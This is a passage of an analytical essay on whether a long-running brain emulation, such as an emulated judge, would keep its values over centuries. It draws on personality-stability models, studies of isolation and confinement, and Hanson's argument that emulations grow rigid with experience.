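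Whether people change for the better or for the worse matters a great deal for trust, and Molouki and colleagues found that people foresaw improvement much better than decline. In the one-year study, those whose personality scores got worse had predicted an average gain of almost 4 points out of 100, but fell by about 12. Those who improved had predicted a gain of about 8 points and gained 13. Chance errors in the first test would produce some of this difference, because people who happened to score too high would tend to score lower the second time. Even so, a source imagining how she might change will probably think of growing wiser more readily than of growing callous.

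### Promises and vows

Suppose the judge promises, on the day of her scan, that her emulation will still put human welfare first in three hundred years. For the reasons above, we should trust this less as a forecast. Her sincerity doesn't help much, since people who make these errors are usually sincere too. The promise also gives her later self a reason to resist change, but only for as long as that self cares about keeping promises, which is a value that might also drift.

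Asking an emulated judge after a century would not settle whether her values had drifted. Molouki and colleagues found that people underestimate how much they have already changed, and Wright and colleagues suggest that people may see a successful change as uncovering who they always were. The judge could therefore honestly report that she had only become more herself, even if her values had changed.

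Religious vows are the nearest human equivalent to such a promise, because monks and nuns commit themselves for life and many live among others who have done the same. But the proportion who keep their vows is a poor guide to the chance that an emulation would stay faithful. Religious communities usually test candidates for years before final vows, and anyone who looks only at the elderly members misses those who left. Members may also stay after losing their faith because they have nowhere else to go, or leave with their values unchanged.

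Smallenbroek and colleagues cite a study of English police trainees suggesting that training strengthens values mainly in people who already hold them. Smallenbroek and Stanciu warn that people with strong social values may be more likely to keep answering surveys, so a study that includes only those who never drop out could overstate how durable such values are. Values also change in people committed to a cause. The priorities of the 1,209 peace activists and sympathisers in one of the two German panels kept shifting well into adulthood.

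## What do lifetime figures predict for centuries?

Human data support two very different forecasts for a mind in its third century. If a trait's stability keeps falling at the rate psychologists have measured in adults, the mind will by then resemble its source little more than a stranger would. If something fixed keeps part of the trait stable, the resemblance will level off and last. The two forecasts barely differ over the first thirty years, and few studies have followed adults for longer than that.

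### Steady decay

In the decay model, which the sociologist David Heise published in 1969, no part of a trait is permanent and stability multiplies: if it is .99 over one year, it is .99 × .99 over two. Conley fitted a model of this kind to 60 studies that had tested people repeatedly. Asendorpf (1992), in *Beyond stability*, gives the formula:

observed correlation = R × sⁿ

Here R is the reliability of the questionnaire, s is the true stability over one year, and n is the number of years. For neuroticism, with R at .90 and s at .98, the formula predicts a correlation of .61 after 19 years and .36 after 45. The correlations measured in the studies were .62 and .33. Conley also estimated s at .98 for extraversion, .995 for IQ, and .93 for self-opinion, which mostly meant life satisfaction.

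Because R describes only the questionnaire, the true resemblance between a mind and its earlier self after n years is sⁿ. The twenty-year MIDUS results imply an annual stability of about .99 or slightly more. At .99, the resemblance is .37 after 100 years and .05 after 300. At Conley's .98, it is .13 after 100 years and nearly zero after 300. A one-year study could not reliably distinguish .98 from .99, although the difference is large over a century.

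These figures are for broad personality traits, and values may decay faster. The social values of the couples first tested in the 1930s had an estimated stability of .67 over ten years. At that rate, the correlation after a century would be .02.

### A plateau

Fraley and Roberts (2005), in *Patterns of Continuity*, noticed that some correlations stop falling. They pooled 124 samples of people tested more than once. Neuroticism at age 1 correlated only modestly with neuroticism a few years later, but the correlation then levelled off at about .20 to .30 instead of shrinking towards zero. To explain this, they proposed a model in which a person and her surroundings influence each other from year to year:

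P(t) = a × P(t−1) + c × E(t−1) + e × C + random events

E(t) = b × E(t−1) + d × P(t−1) + random events

P is the person's level of the trait in year t, and E is how much her surroundings encourage it. P and E can reinforce each other, since an anxious person may choose a partner who makes her more anxious. C is a fixed influence, such as her genes, that acts on the trait every year.

The effects of chance events and of the person's starting level fade, because only part of each year's level carries over to the next. But the constant acts every year, so she keeps returning to a level that it sets. Two measurements a century apart will still correlate to the extent that both reflect the constant. If e is zero, nothing renews the old pattern and the correlation falls to zero, as in the decay model.

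For neuroticism, Fraley and Roberts estimated e at .33. They had no data on people's surroundings, so they set a, b, c and d equal to one another, and the best fit was .35. These values give a plateau of about .24 for people first measured at age 1 and .51 for people first measured as adults. The infants' plateau is lower because the constant had less time to shape them before the first measurement. The model's typical error in predicting the observed correlations was .186, compared with .250 for a version without the constant. The smaller error is evidence for a plateau, but the data stopped at age 30.

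Anusic and Schimmack (2016), in *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being*, proposed a much higher plateau. They pooled longitudinal studies using a related model and attributed 83 per cent of the reliable variation in personality traits to stable influences. The correlation stops falling when it reaches this stable share, so their plateau would be .83.

### Why the data do not settle it

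The table compares decay, in which stability is multiplied by .99 each year, with a plateau at .55. In the plateau column, 55 per cent of the variation is fixed, and the stability of the rest is multiplied by .975 each year.

| Years | Decay at .99 a year | Plateau at .55 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | .90 | .90 |
| 20 | .82 | .82 |
| 30 | .74 | .76 |
| 50 | .61 | .68 |
| 100 | .37 | .59 |
| 300 | .05 | .55 |

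Fraley and Roberts made the same point with real correlations from adults, which averaged about .65. They drew two curves through them, one falling to zero and the other levelling off near .55, a value chosen for illustration rather than estimated. To tell the curves apart even after fifty years, researchers would have to distinguish a correlation of .61 from one of .68 after removing the effects of noise and drop-out. The existing fifty- and sixty-year studies can't do this for adults, because they began with teenagers.

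Another approach is to test the same people at least four times, to separate the fixed part of a trait from measurement noise. Schimmack (2019), in *open soep no significant personality change over 12 years*, did this with a German panel tested in 2005, 2009, 2013 and 2017. His estimates of the fixed share ranged from 64 per cent for conscientiousness to 74 per cent for extraversion. For neuroticism, his estimates imply true correlations of .80 over four years, .72 over eight and .69 over twelve. If the decay were steady, the correlation would fall by the same proportion in the third four years as in the second, reaching .65 at twelve years. The evidence for a plateau in this panel rests on differences of about .04, from a questionnaire with three items per trait.

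Schimmack also came to doubt the high plateau that he and Anusic had estimated. In their model, temporary departures from a person's usual level have an annual stability of only about .3, so the correlation reaches its plateau within a few years, and a twenty-year correlation should be as high as a ten-year one. In MIDUS it was lower for all five traits, and he concluded that the model overstated the fixed share. The German data also suggested that the temporary departures fade more slowly, with annual stabilities of .65 to .79. *Environmental influences on neuroticism in adulthood* (Jeronimus, Riese and Ormel, 2015) likewise describes a small but steady drop in correlations as the interval grows.

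Some influences may also look fixed only because nobody has watched them for long enough. If the seemingly permanent part of a trait had an annual stability of .995, it would lose only 6 per cent over the twelve years of the German panel, which would be easy to miss, but 78 per cent over three centuries.

### An exceptionally honest source

Suppose the operators choose the judge because she is two standard deviations above average in honesty, which puts her ahead of about 98 per cent of people. Her expected position later is 2r standard deviations above average, where r is the correlation. People who start where she does will vary around that point with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²).

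If r is .99 over one year, it falls to .37 over 100 years, so the expected position is +0.73 and the outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.93. The average person is then 0.73 ÷ 0.93 = 0.79 of these standard deviations below the expected position. If the outcomes are normally distributed, 22 per cent of them fall below the average person.

| Assumption | r | Expected position | Chance of being below average |
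|---|---|---|---|
| .99 a year, 100 years | .37 | +0.73 | 22% |
| .98 a year, 100 years | .13 | +0.27 | 39% |
| .99 a year, 300 years | .05 | +0.10 | 46% |
| Plateau of .55 | .55 | +1.10 | 9% |
| Plateau of .83 | .83 | +1.66 | 0.1% |

A stranger picked at random would have a 50 per cent chance of being below average. At 300 years, the judge's risk could be almost that high or close to zero, and the evidence isn't enough to tell which. An operator who restarted her every twenty years would keep her in the range where the .99 and .55 curves agree.

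All these figures assume that honesty is normally distributed at both times, with the same average and spread. The average could easily shift. If everyone's honesty fell by one standard deviation over the period, the correlations would not change, but on the .55 plateau the chance that the judge would end up less honest than today's average person would rise from 9 to 45 per cent.

The spread of honesty among minds could change too. Asendorpf objects to treating regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scorers to move towards the average, as a natural law. If honesty drifts at random with nothing pulling it back, minds grow ever more different from one another. The judge's expected position stays at +2 but becomes less certain. With the same correlation of .37, her chance of being below average is still 22 per cent, but her chance of ending up more than two of the original standard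 deviations below average is about 6 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent if the spread stays the same. Unlimited drift would therefore produce more extremely dishonest minds, even though the average outcome looks better.

The judge may also be less exceptional than she seems, because operators who pick the highest scorer will tend to pick someone whose score was partly luck. If the honesty test has a reliability of .80, people who score two standard deviations above average really stand about 1.8 above it, and the copy would start from that lower level.

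### Lapses along the way

Even a judge who always returns to her usual level could do serious damage during a bad spell. If her honesty varies around that level in a normal distribution, there is a 2.3 per cent chance at any given time that it will be at least two standard deviations below it. Divide three centuries into 15 periods of twenty years, and suppose that her state in each period is independent of the others. The chance of at least one such lapse is then

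1 − (1 − .023)¹⁵ = .29

or about 29 per cent. Faster recovery makes this figure worse. With an annual stability of .7, which is typical of the German panel, less than a fifth of a departure remains after five years. Three centuries would then contain about 60 nearly independent periods, and the chance of at least one lapse would be about 75 per cent. Each lapse would be shorter, but a judge needs only one bad year to take a bribe. If the lapses came in clusters, perhaps because one kind of case always provoked them, the chance of having at least one would be lower.

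Large short-term changes seem to be common in people. Roemer, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *The base-rate and longer-term relevance of year-to-year change in personality traits*, followed 7,005 Germans for up to six years. From one year to the next, about 20 per cent of trait scores moved by at least one standard deviation. Measurement noise alone could produce a figure like this, since scores on a test with a reliability of .7 would move that far about 20 per cent of the time even if nobody changed. Much of the change faded in later years, but some of it lasted, particularly after large decreases, and noise doesn't easily explain that. If honesty behaves the same way, a bad lapse might leave the judge permanently a little less honest.

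Long-lasting difficulties can also change the level to which people return. *Mutual Reinforcement Between Neuroticism and Life Experiences*, which tested people five times over 16 years, found that such difficulties and a worsening quality of life each predicted small increases in neuroticism. Changes driven by experience lasted more than a decade. A plateau calculated from a person's first sixty years could therefore be wrong by the time she is three hundred.

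### Which constants an emulation keeps

The constant in the plateau model could lie in the person or in her surroundings. Fraley and Roberts point out that both versions predict the same correlations, so researchers cannot use human data of this kind to tell them apart. The difference matters for an emulation because scanning a brain does not copy the surroundings.

Genes are the usual candidate for the constant. An emulation keeps what the source's genes have already built, but it has no working genes unless its makers model them. It is unclear whether this would make the emulation less stable. As Asendorpf notes, a person's DNA stays the same, but individual genes switch on and off over a lifetime, so gene activity can cause change as well as prevent it.

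A scan should also capture the effects of early experience. Fraley and Roberts cite attachment theorists, who hold that children's expectations of other people settle early and last. In the equations, nothing that happens to a person can alter C. But a brain stores early lessons in connections that later learning can modify, so those lessons might last through seventy years of further experience but not three hundred.

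If her colleagues' expectations are a large part of what keeps the judge fair, her plateau as an emulation could be much lower than it was in life. Operators could give her a virtual courtroom that never changes, which no human career offers. It would be harder to supply the expectations, because her colleagues would be living a thousand times more slowly than she does.

An emulation might also have more control over its surroundings than a human. In the model, people become more stable when they shape their environment and it shapes them in return. If the judge could choose her own cases, companions and reading, her character might change less, but the same process would also entrench any flaw she picked up.

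### From a population to one mind

The percentages in the table describe a large group of people who all start with the judge's score, not the judge herself. Asendorpf illustrates the problem with two imaginary groups of six people that have the same averages, the same spread and the same correlation of .49 between two tests. In one group, four people change by the same amount and the other two change differently. In the other group, everyone's change differs somewhat from the average. An operator who knew only the correlation could not tell whether to expect moderate drift in every emulation or severe drift in a few.

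Some people are steadier than others. Wright and Jackson (2022), in *Are Some People More Consistent?*, studied 21,616 people in four panels lasting up to twelve years. They correlated each person's initial pattern of answers with that person's later patterns. On average, the resemblance declined slowly over time, but it increased for between 9 and 30 per cent of people, depending on the panel, as they moved back towards their earlier selves. The researchers attribute this to people choosing and shaping surroundings that suit them, so emulations of these people might lose their extra steadiness if they couldn't do the same.

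People who were agreeable, conscientious or low in neuroticism had steadier patterns than others. Operators would probably favour such people as sources anyway, which is a reason to expect less drift than the population figures suggest. How much less is unknown, because a person who is unusually steady for twelve years may owe it as much to a settled marriage or a secure job as to her brain.

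## What do isolation and long confinement do to people?

A mind that runs much faster than everyone it knows is isolated even if nobody locks it up. At a speed-up of 1,000, a friend who replies the next day keeps it waiting for 2.7 subjective years. Studies of isolated people suggest that a mind left alone like this would suffer and might break down, and that a mind with good company would probably cope for at least a year or two. Researchers know much less about what isolation does to people's values.

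### How speed isolates

| Wait in calendar time | Speed-up of 5 | Speed-up of 100 | Speed-up of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 50 seconds | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| 1 minute | 5 minutes | 1.7 hours | 17 hours |
| 1 hour | 5 hours | 4.2 days | 6 weeks |
| 1 day | 5 days | 3.3 months | 2.7 years |

At a speed-up of 5, dealing with humans would be tiresome but possible. At 1,000, live speech is hopeless, because each word of an ordinary sentence lasts nearly seven minutes. Written messages avoid that problem, but the mind still has to wait while the human reads, thinks and types.

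Operators could pause the emulation while it waits, which would spare it the delay but also stop its work. They could instead slow it to human speed for a conversation, but any colleagues who kept running at full speed would experience six weeks during an hour's talk.

In *The Age of Em*, a book about a society of emulations, the economist Robin Hanson expects minds to avoid isolation by keeping company with others of the same speed. Minds that often talk to each other have a reason to match speeds, so he thinks they would settle at a few common ones. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, he puts the typical speed at 1,000 times human and expects emulations to crowd into a few very dense cities. At that speed, signal delay would limit how far apart they could live. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a conversation feels natural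 with a subjective lag of up to 0.2 seconds, the round trip can take only 0.2 milliseconds, so the minds must be within about 20 kilometres of each other.

A fast mind therefore need not be lonely if someone runs companions for it. An operator who emulates only the trusted judge puts her in conditions much closer to solitary confinement.

### Sensory deprivation

The most extreme experiments removed nearly all stimulation. In the early 1950s, psychologists at McGill University in Montreal paid male students $20 a day to lie on a bed in a lit cubicle, wearing translucent goggles, gloves and cardboard cuffs that blurred sight and touch. In *Effects of Decreased Variation in the Sensory Environment* (1954), Bexton, Heron and Scott described 22 of these students and found that few would stay more than two or three days. The students struggled to think in an orderly way, did worse on mental tests,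 and often had hallucinations.

The same laboratory tested whether isolation makes people easier to persuade. It played students recordings that argued for telepathy, ghosts and other psychic phenomena. Heron's *The Pathology of Boredom* (1957) reports that the recordings swayed students in the cubicles more than students who heard them in normal conditions, and that some of the isolated group later went to the library for books on the subject. The experiment tested beliefs about the paranormal rather than values such as honesty, and the isolation lasted only days. Still, the result suggests that an understimulated emulation might give too much weight to whatever its operator sent it.

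People's expectations probably caused some of the more dramatic symptoms. Orne and Scheibe (1964) left volunteers for four hours in an ordinary lit room with things to do. Ten of them first went through a medical interview, signed a release form and received a "panic button"; another ten were told they were a control group. The first ten showed more of the symptoms associated with sensory deprivation, although the room was the same. But expectation can't explain why the paid students at McGill gave up easy money after a couple of days. An emulation that knew this research would also have expectations about how isolation would affect it.

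### Solitary confinement

Prisoners in solitary confinement typically spend about 23 hours a day alone in a cell. They have light, books and perhaps a television, so their situation is more like that of a lone emulation with a library than the McGill cubicle was.

The most disputed study is *One Year Longitudinal Study of the Psychological Effects of Administrative Segregation* (O'Keefe, Klebe and colleagues, 2011), conducted in Colorado's state prisons between 2007 and 2010. The researchers expected isolated prisoners to deteriorate, and those with mental illness to deteriorate fastest. Of the 302 men they approached, 270 agreed to take part and 23 later withdrew. The study compared five groups: isolated prisoners with and without mental illness, prisoners with and without mental illness in ordinary prisons, and patients in a special prison for the mentally ill. A research assistant gave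 the men questionnaires about every three months for a year, covering depression, anxiety, psychosis, hostility, withdrawal and cognitive problems.

Neither prediction held. Isolated men reported more symptoms than the general public, but so did most of the comparison groups. Every group improved at first and then levelled off, and isolated men with mental illness did not get worse faster than those without.

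One critic quoted in Solitary Watch's *Controversial Colorado Study Shows Prisoners “Improve” in Solitary Confinement* called the study's approach "fatally flawed", while Jamie Fellner, a Human Rights Watch lawyer on the advisory board, defended it as serious research. The men had spent an average of 30 days in segregation before their first test, and Peter Scharff Smith's *The Effects of Solitary Confinement* raises the possibility that isolation had already harmed them by then, which the study would have missed. Some men also moved between isolation and ordinary prison during the year, which blurred the comparison.

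In *Reflections on Colorado's Administrative Segregation Study* (National Institute of Justice, 2017), one of the researchers answers the study's critics. She points out that the men reported plenty of symptoms on questionnaires, despite the charge that prisoners hide them. She accepts that the groups were imperfect but says that no better ones were feasible without assigning prisoners to isolation at random. She concedes that the ratings by guards and clinicians, which could have been used to check the men's own accounts, were too poor to be much use. The article cites a later meta-analysis that found small to moderate harm from segregation, about the same as from imprisonment in general. That meta-analysis excluded 91 per cent of the studies found, mostly because of weak designs.

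Solitary confinement looks more harmful in studies of behaviour. Kaba and colleagues (2014), in *Solitary Confinement and Risk of Self-Harm Among Jail Inmates*, examined nearly 245,000 admissions to New York City's jails. About 7 per cent included time in solitary, and these accounted for 53 per cent of acts of self-harm. Some of the gap must be due to which prisoners are sent to solitary, and some prisoners may hurt themselves to get out, but a large difference remained after the researchers adjusted for serious mental illness and length of stay.

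The Colorado result is easy to overinterpret. The study compared isolation with ordinary prison, which is itself stressful and where many of the men were already unwell, so it can't show how isolation would affect a healthy judge who had been living a full life. Colorado's isolated prisoners could also earn televisions and extra family visits, and they stayed in segregation for about two years on average. An emulation running alone at 1,000 times human speed would experience two years in under 18 hours of real time.

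### Antarctic winters

People who spend the winter at an Antarctic station chose to go, work with colleagues and know roughly when they will leave. Palinkas and colleagues (2004) interviewed 313 people after winters at two American stations and found that 5.2 per cent met the criteria for a psychiatric disorder, most often a mood or adjustment disorder. Milder problems such as poor sleep, irritability and difficulty concentrating are much more common.

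Some people who winter in Antarctica seem to benefit. In an earlier study, Palinkas compared 327 US Navy men who had wintered there with 2,396 who had qualified for the posting but served elsewhere. The winterers had fewer hospital admissions in later years. Both groups had passed the same screening, which makes it less likely that the winterers were healthier to begin with.

Confinement may also physically change the brain. Stahn and colleagues (2019) scanned nine people before and after 14 months at a German Antarctic station. Part of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, had shrunk by about 7 per cent relative to controls, and people with more shrinkage did worse on some tests of spatial thinking and attention. The sample was very small, and the researchers could not separate the effects of monotony from those of lacking company. But if monotony weakens memory through the brain's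 normal rules of learning, a faithful emulation would be vulnerable too, despite having no physical tissue.

### Simulated space missions

Space agencies have run the most closely monitored confinement studies. In Mars-500, six men aged 27 to 38 spent 520 days, from June 2010 to November 2011, in a sealed 550-cubic-metre facility in Moscow. They trained together beforehand, did daily maintenance and experiments, and simulated a Mars landing halfway through. For most of the mission, their messages took as long to arrive as on a real flight. Basner, Dinges and colleagues tracked the crew's movement and sleep continuously and their moods every week (*Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, 2014).

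All six finished, and the group averages look reassuring. On scales from 0 to 100, depression rose from 1.5 in the first quarter of the mission to 2.8 in the last, and confusion from 4.6 to 7.7. The men differed greatly, however:

- One reported symptoms of depression in 93 per cent of weeks, though they reached clinical levels in only eight of 74.
- Another developed insomnia that got worse as the mission went on, and made most of the crew's errors on a test of alertness.
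- A third drifted onto a 25-hour day, and a fourth took to sleeping in two shifts. For a fifth of the mission, one or other of them was asleep while the rest were awake, or awake while the rest slept.
- The remaining two showed no disturbance at all.

These patterns appeared early and persisted. On average, lasting differences between the men accounted for 55 per cent of the variation in their answers. This suggests that a short trial could help screen candidates, since the men who would struggle had mostly shown it within months. But the depressed man had also scored lowest on a pre-mission test of the tendency to present oneself favourably, and three others never reported any symptoms of depression in 74 weeks, so some of the men who seemed content may have been less frank.

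The crew reported 41 conflicts with mission control, which gave the orders and answered late, and only eight with one another. An emulated judge would be in the same position with her human overseers, and if she ran at 1,000 times human speed, she would wait even longer for replies than an astronaut does. NASA's simulations impose delays of up to 22 minutes each way, or 44 minutes for a round trip. She would experience 44 minutes in 2.6 seconds of calendar time, which is less than most people need to compose an answer.

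Larger samples support the view that circumstances matter more than time, at least within the first year. *Summary Results From the Assessment of Psychology in Extreme Environments* (Bell, Miller and colleagues, 2026) combined data on 121 people in 40 teams, including astronauts in orbit for 150 to 350 days and crews confined on Earth for 45 to 240 days. Nobody became clinically depressed. Positive feelings declined with time, but stress and negative feelings varied widely between people and had more to do with particular events than with time in confinement.

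NASA has since finished two longer missions in its CHAPEA (Crew Health and Performance Exploration Analog) programme. Each shut four volunteers in a mock Mars base in Houston for 378 days. The second crew came out on 31 October 2026. Loggins's *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars* (2026) describes their year as having no windows, outside sounds or live calls home. Jspace News' *NASA's second yearlong simulated Mars mission ends* (2026) mentions a simulated two-week loss of contact with Earth. If an emulation ran 1,000 times faster than a human, its overseer could cause an equally long blackout by leaving for about 20 minutes.

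The second crew's medical officer spoke of "living in captivity of our own free will" (The Straits Times, *Crew from NASA’s simulated Mars mission emerges after 378 days in isolation*, 2026). The first crew's commander said the year had brought her closer to her crewmates and to people at home (Wall, *NASA's 1st year-long mock Mars mission wraps up in Houston*). Volunteers are unlikely to complain at a welcome ceremony. NASA has not announced when it will publish the second crew's results.

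### Decades in prison and years in retreat

Only prisons confine large numbers of people for decades. Zamble (1992) followed 25 long-term prisoners in Canada for about seven years and found no general deterioration. The prisoners became less anxious and depressed, and got into less trouble. Hulley, Crewe and Wright (2016), in *Re-examining the Problems of Long-Term Imprisonment*, surveyed about 300 people in England and Wales who had received long life sentences when young. Those well into their sentences found most problems less severe than those just starting did. The survey compared different people at one time, so the difference could partly reflect changes in prisons or in who goes to them.

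Hulley and colleagues doubt that prisoners who cope stay the same. In interviews, many long-serving prisoners said they had remade themselves around the sentence, often through religion, education or remorse, and some had become emotionally guarded to survive. Liem and Kunst (2013) found more harmful changes among 25 people in the United States who had served an average of 19 years for murder. After their release, many still distrusted others, struggled with relationships and found ordinary decisions hard. The sample was small, and violence before or during prison could have caused some of these problems.

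Albert Woodfox spent more than four decades in solitary confinement in Louisiana, mostly in a cell for 23 hours a day, before his release in 2016. In his memoir *Solitary* (2019), he describes attacks of claustrophobia, but also reading constantly, keeping his political commitments, and teaching another prisoner to read by calling through the bars. His case shows that a person can keep his mind and principles through forty years of near-isolation, but not how often people do, because those who broke down seldom wrote books. Woodfox also wasn't completely isolated, since he could talk to the men in nearby cells.

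Voluntary seclusion can be good for people. In the Shamatha Project, researchers randomly assigned 60 experienced meditators to a three-month retreat or a waiting list. The retreat improved sustained attention, and Zanesco and colleagues (2018) found that participants still had part of the gain seven years later. The participants meditated in a group, with a teacher, and went home afterwards. Some people spend much longer in retreat, such as the British-born Buddhist nun Tenzin Palmo, who spent twelve years in a Himalayan cave, but they have usually trained for years beforehand.

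Retreats sometimes go badly. Lindahl and colleagues (2017), in *The Varieties of Contemplative Experience*, interviewed 60 Western Buddhist meditators about difficult experiences, which included terror, delusions and loss of the sense of being a separate self. Some lasted days and others years. The researchers sought out people who had had such experiences, so their figures don't measure how common these are.

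### Distress, thinking, character and values

These findings concern several kinds of change, and the one that matters most for trust has had the least study.

Distress is the best documented effect. It varies greatly between people and usually eases as they adapt or once they leave. Problems with thinking are common under severe deprivation or chronic sleep loss. The McGill students recovered soon after leaving the cubicle, but researchers have less evidence on recovery from long confinement. The review *Sleep in Isolated, Confined, and Extreme (ICE)* cites a finding that the Mars-500 crew still took longer to fall asleep after they got out than they had before confinement.

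Few confinement studies give people the same trait questionnaire before and after, so the evidence on lasting changes in character is mostly indirect. The Mars-500 crew's moods suggest that a year and a half of confinement mainly brings out differences that already exist. The released prisoners' distrust suggests that two decades can have lasting effects. If the emulated judge came to distrust everyone outside her courtroom, she could become a worse judge even if she stayed intelligent and good-tempered.

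The evidence about values is fragmentary. The McGill students became easier to persuade for a few days. Long-serving prisoners and meditators sometimes report strong new beliefs that last, and they often endorse the change. None of these studies measured changes in people's honesty or concern for others, and a crew member who scored zero for depression every week could still have grown more contemptuous of mission control.

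### What makes confinement bearable

Isolated prisoners and Antarctic winterers both live in cramped quarters far from home. The winterers chose to be there, have colleagues and useful work, control more of their day, and know roughly when they will leave. Because these advantages nearly always come together, researchers can't tell how much each contributes.

Company seems to be among the most important factors, though bad company can be worse than none. In an earlier Moscow simulation, three crews who had not trained together shared a facility, and one man quit on day 63, probably because of a conflict at a New Year's party. Work matters too. The Mars-500 crew rated their workload much lower after the first quarter and moved about less and less, which Basner and colleagues take as a sign of monotony. Their activity rose sharply as the end of the mission approached, which fits the idea that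 a known end date keeps people going.

It is hard to give an emulation real choice. The Mars-500 crew could leave whenever they liked. The judge may agree to everything on the day of her scan, but if she can leave only by having the operator switch her off, her later self has much less freedom than the crew had. A fixed term has a similar problem, because somebody must decide what happens to her when it ends. The operator could offer her a slower life among humans, which would at least give her something to look forward to.

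The effects of control are even harder to predict. A prisoner's guards can lock the door and turn off the light, but they can't edit his mood or decide how tired he feels, as an operator could with an emulation. Nobody knows how people would react to living under that power, even if the operator never used it.

### Alone, or in a virtual town

A common objection to letting a copied person think for centuries is that somebody alone for even a few years would go mad. Dourado, in *Disembodied paleolithic minds will go crazy*, argues more broadly that humans evolved for Stone Age life and already fit modern life badly, so emulated minds would fit life as an emulation even worse. He worries partly about losing the body and its signals, which the company of others would not replace.

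The usual reply to the problem of isolation is to emulate a whole community. In one version, a research team does five years' thinking in a week, which requires running about 260 times faster than real time. The team lives in a virtual copy of a pleasant town that supplies water, food and an internet without anyone having to maintain them. The group includes at least 30 people, and ideally a few hundred, with friends and family among them.

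On the human evidence, the prediction that everyone in the town would go mad looks wrong, so long as the town works as described and the operators choose people who get on. Residents would have most of what Antarctic winterers have, with more space and comfort. At five years, the project would last longer than nearly all the studies of volunteers, but not as long as many prison sentences that people get through without losing their sanity.

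We can't assume the same holds over centuries. The table shows how much calendar time a mind would need to live through the period each kind of evidence covers.

| Evidence | Duration | Calendar time at a speed-up of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| McGill cubicles | 2–3 days | about 4 minutes |
| Colorado study | 1 year | 9 hours |
| Mars-500 | 520 days | 12.5 hours |
| Canadian prisoners | 7 years | 2.6 days |
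| Released US prisoners | 19 years on average | 7 days |
| Albert Woodfox | over 40 years | about 15 days |

Short studies can also miss slow effects. *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System* reports that the crew's stress and sleep did not change during a 105-day pilot for Mars-500. The 520-day mission, however, disturbed the sleep of several men.

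Rare breakdowns would become likely over a long enough time. Suppose a well-chosen resident has the Antarctic winterers' 5.2 per cent risk of a psychiatric disorder each year, and the years are independent. Her chance of at least one episode is 1 − .948²⁰ = 66 per cent over twenty years, and over 99 per cent in a century. A town of 30 would have one or two cases a year. Assuming independence probably overstates the risk for most residents. In Mars-500 the same people kept having trouble, so the risk may fall mainly on a vulnerable few, and the steadiest might go centuries without an episode. Most of the Antarctic disorders were also treatable, and a town can have doctors.

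The town has drawbacks that a single emulation doesn't. At the LessWrong memo's prices, a subjective century for thirty minds would cost about $210 billion. The judge's friends and relatives must agree to be scanned, and nobody would have chosen them for their trustworthiness. If her husband refuses, she will live a year for every nine hours of his life, and may finish grieving for him in less than a day of his time.

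Sceptics of the town add that no one would accept a plan to shut AI safety researchers in a house for ten years without outside contact and then trust their conclusions. The same objection applies to a simulation, which is stranger than a house. Defenders answer that advanced AI may soon make the ordinary world just as strange, in which case a carefully designed town could be the safer place to think. They may be right about sanity, but residents who see only each other would also develop a shared culture, and their values could shift together without any of them feeling unwell or noticing the change.

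## Would an emulated mind grow old or rigid?

An emulation has no cells to decay, so it could run for centuries without the diseases that damage many old brains. It would still accumulate experience, and Hanson argues that experience alone eventually makes a mind inflexible. He guesses that an emulation could compete for work for one to a few subjective centuries. Studies of older people suggest that ageing tissue causes much of their mental decline, but researchers can't measure exactly how much because people's brains age as they gain experience.

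### Worn tissue and accumulated learning

Old brains lose neurons and connections, run short of some hormones and may become inflamed. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire, in *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?*, puts the chance of dementia at one in three for people who reach 90. None of this would happen to an emulation unless its makers programmed it in. But an emulation of a seventy-year-old judge would start with any damage already present in the judge's brain when it was scanned.

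Ageing through learning is harder to leave out, because an emulation that stopped learning would be useless for long work. Every case the judge hears changes some connections in her emulated brain, and her habits come to depend on one another. After two centuries under one legal code, she might read every new statute in terms of the old categories, even on perfect hardware.

### Hanson's argument

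Hanson's reasoning has four steps:

1. A system that keeps adapting to particular circumstances becomes fragile and harder to adapt to new ones.
2. The human mind is a system of this kind.
3. An emulation has the same structure, and engineers will understand it too poorly to reorganise it beyond a few small tweaks.
4. So an emulation with enough experience falls behind younger ones, which take over its work.

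His main example is software. Programmers often find that a large program becomes harder to change with every revision, until it is easier to write a new one, and they call this rot. *Why Does Software Rot?*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, explains it by distinguishing content from architecture. Content is whatever people can add or alter without disturbing the rest of the system, and architecture is everything else. A court can add a case to its files in seconds, but to switch from filing by date to filing by subject, it has to move every case. A system's architecture therefore becomes harder to change as its content grows.

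In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson finds the same pattern in firms, empires and legal systems, and in machine-learning systems that struggle with a new field after training in an old one.

Hanson's figures for an emulation's working life vary. In the summary of *The Age of Em*, emulations retire "within a subjective few centuries", while MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) gives a useful career of perhaps one century. At a speed-up of 1,000, these careers would last roughly five weeks to several months of calendar time. He describes the longer figure as a guess, and neither is based on a measurement of how fast minds become rigid.

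Hanson expects wages to fall until they barely cover the rent on a worker's hardware, because anyone can copy a good worker cheaply. Old and young emulations pay the same rent, so if the judge at 250 gets through 10 per cent fewer cases than a younger copy of herself, a court that employs her loses money. Employers of humans tolerate gaps like this because replacements are scarce and need training, but the owner of an emulation can train one copy and duplicate it.

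Competition should therefore keep most working emulations near the age when people do their job best, which Hanson puts at 50 or more. The best age depends on the work. According to the book's figures, quoted by Alexander (2016) in *Book Review*, painters who work by trial and error tend to peak between 46 and 52, and those who start from a concept between 24 and 34.

An emulation can retire without being deleted, because its running costs fall in proportion to its speed. In Alexander's example, an emulation costs $100 a year to run at human speed and has saved $10. At a thousandth of that speed it costs 10 cents a year, which its savings earn at 1 per cent interest. It can keep running indefinitely, though it experiences only about a week of subjective time every twenty years.

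Hanson's limit is the age at which a younger rival does the job more cheaply. A mind could pass that age and still be sane, honest and good at its work. An operator who valued trustworthiness in a judge more than low cost could keep her much longer, if her inflexibility did not also impair her judgment.

### Does software have to rot?

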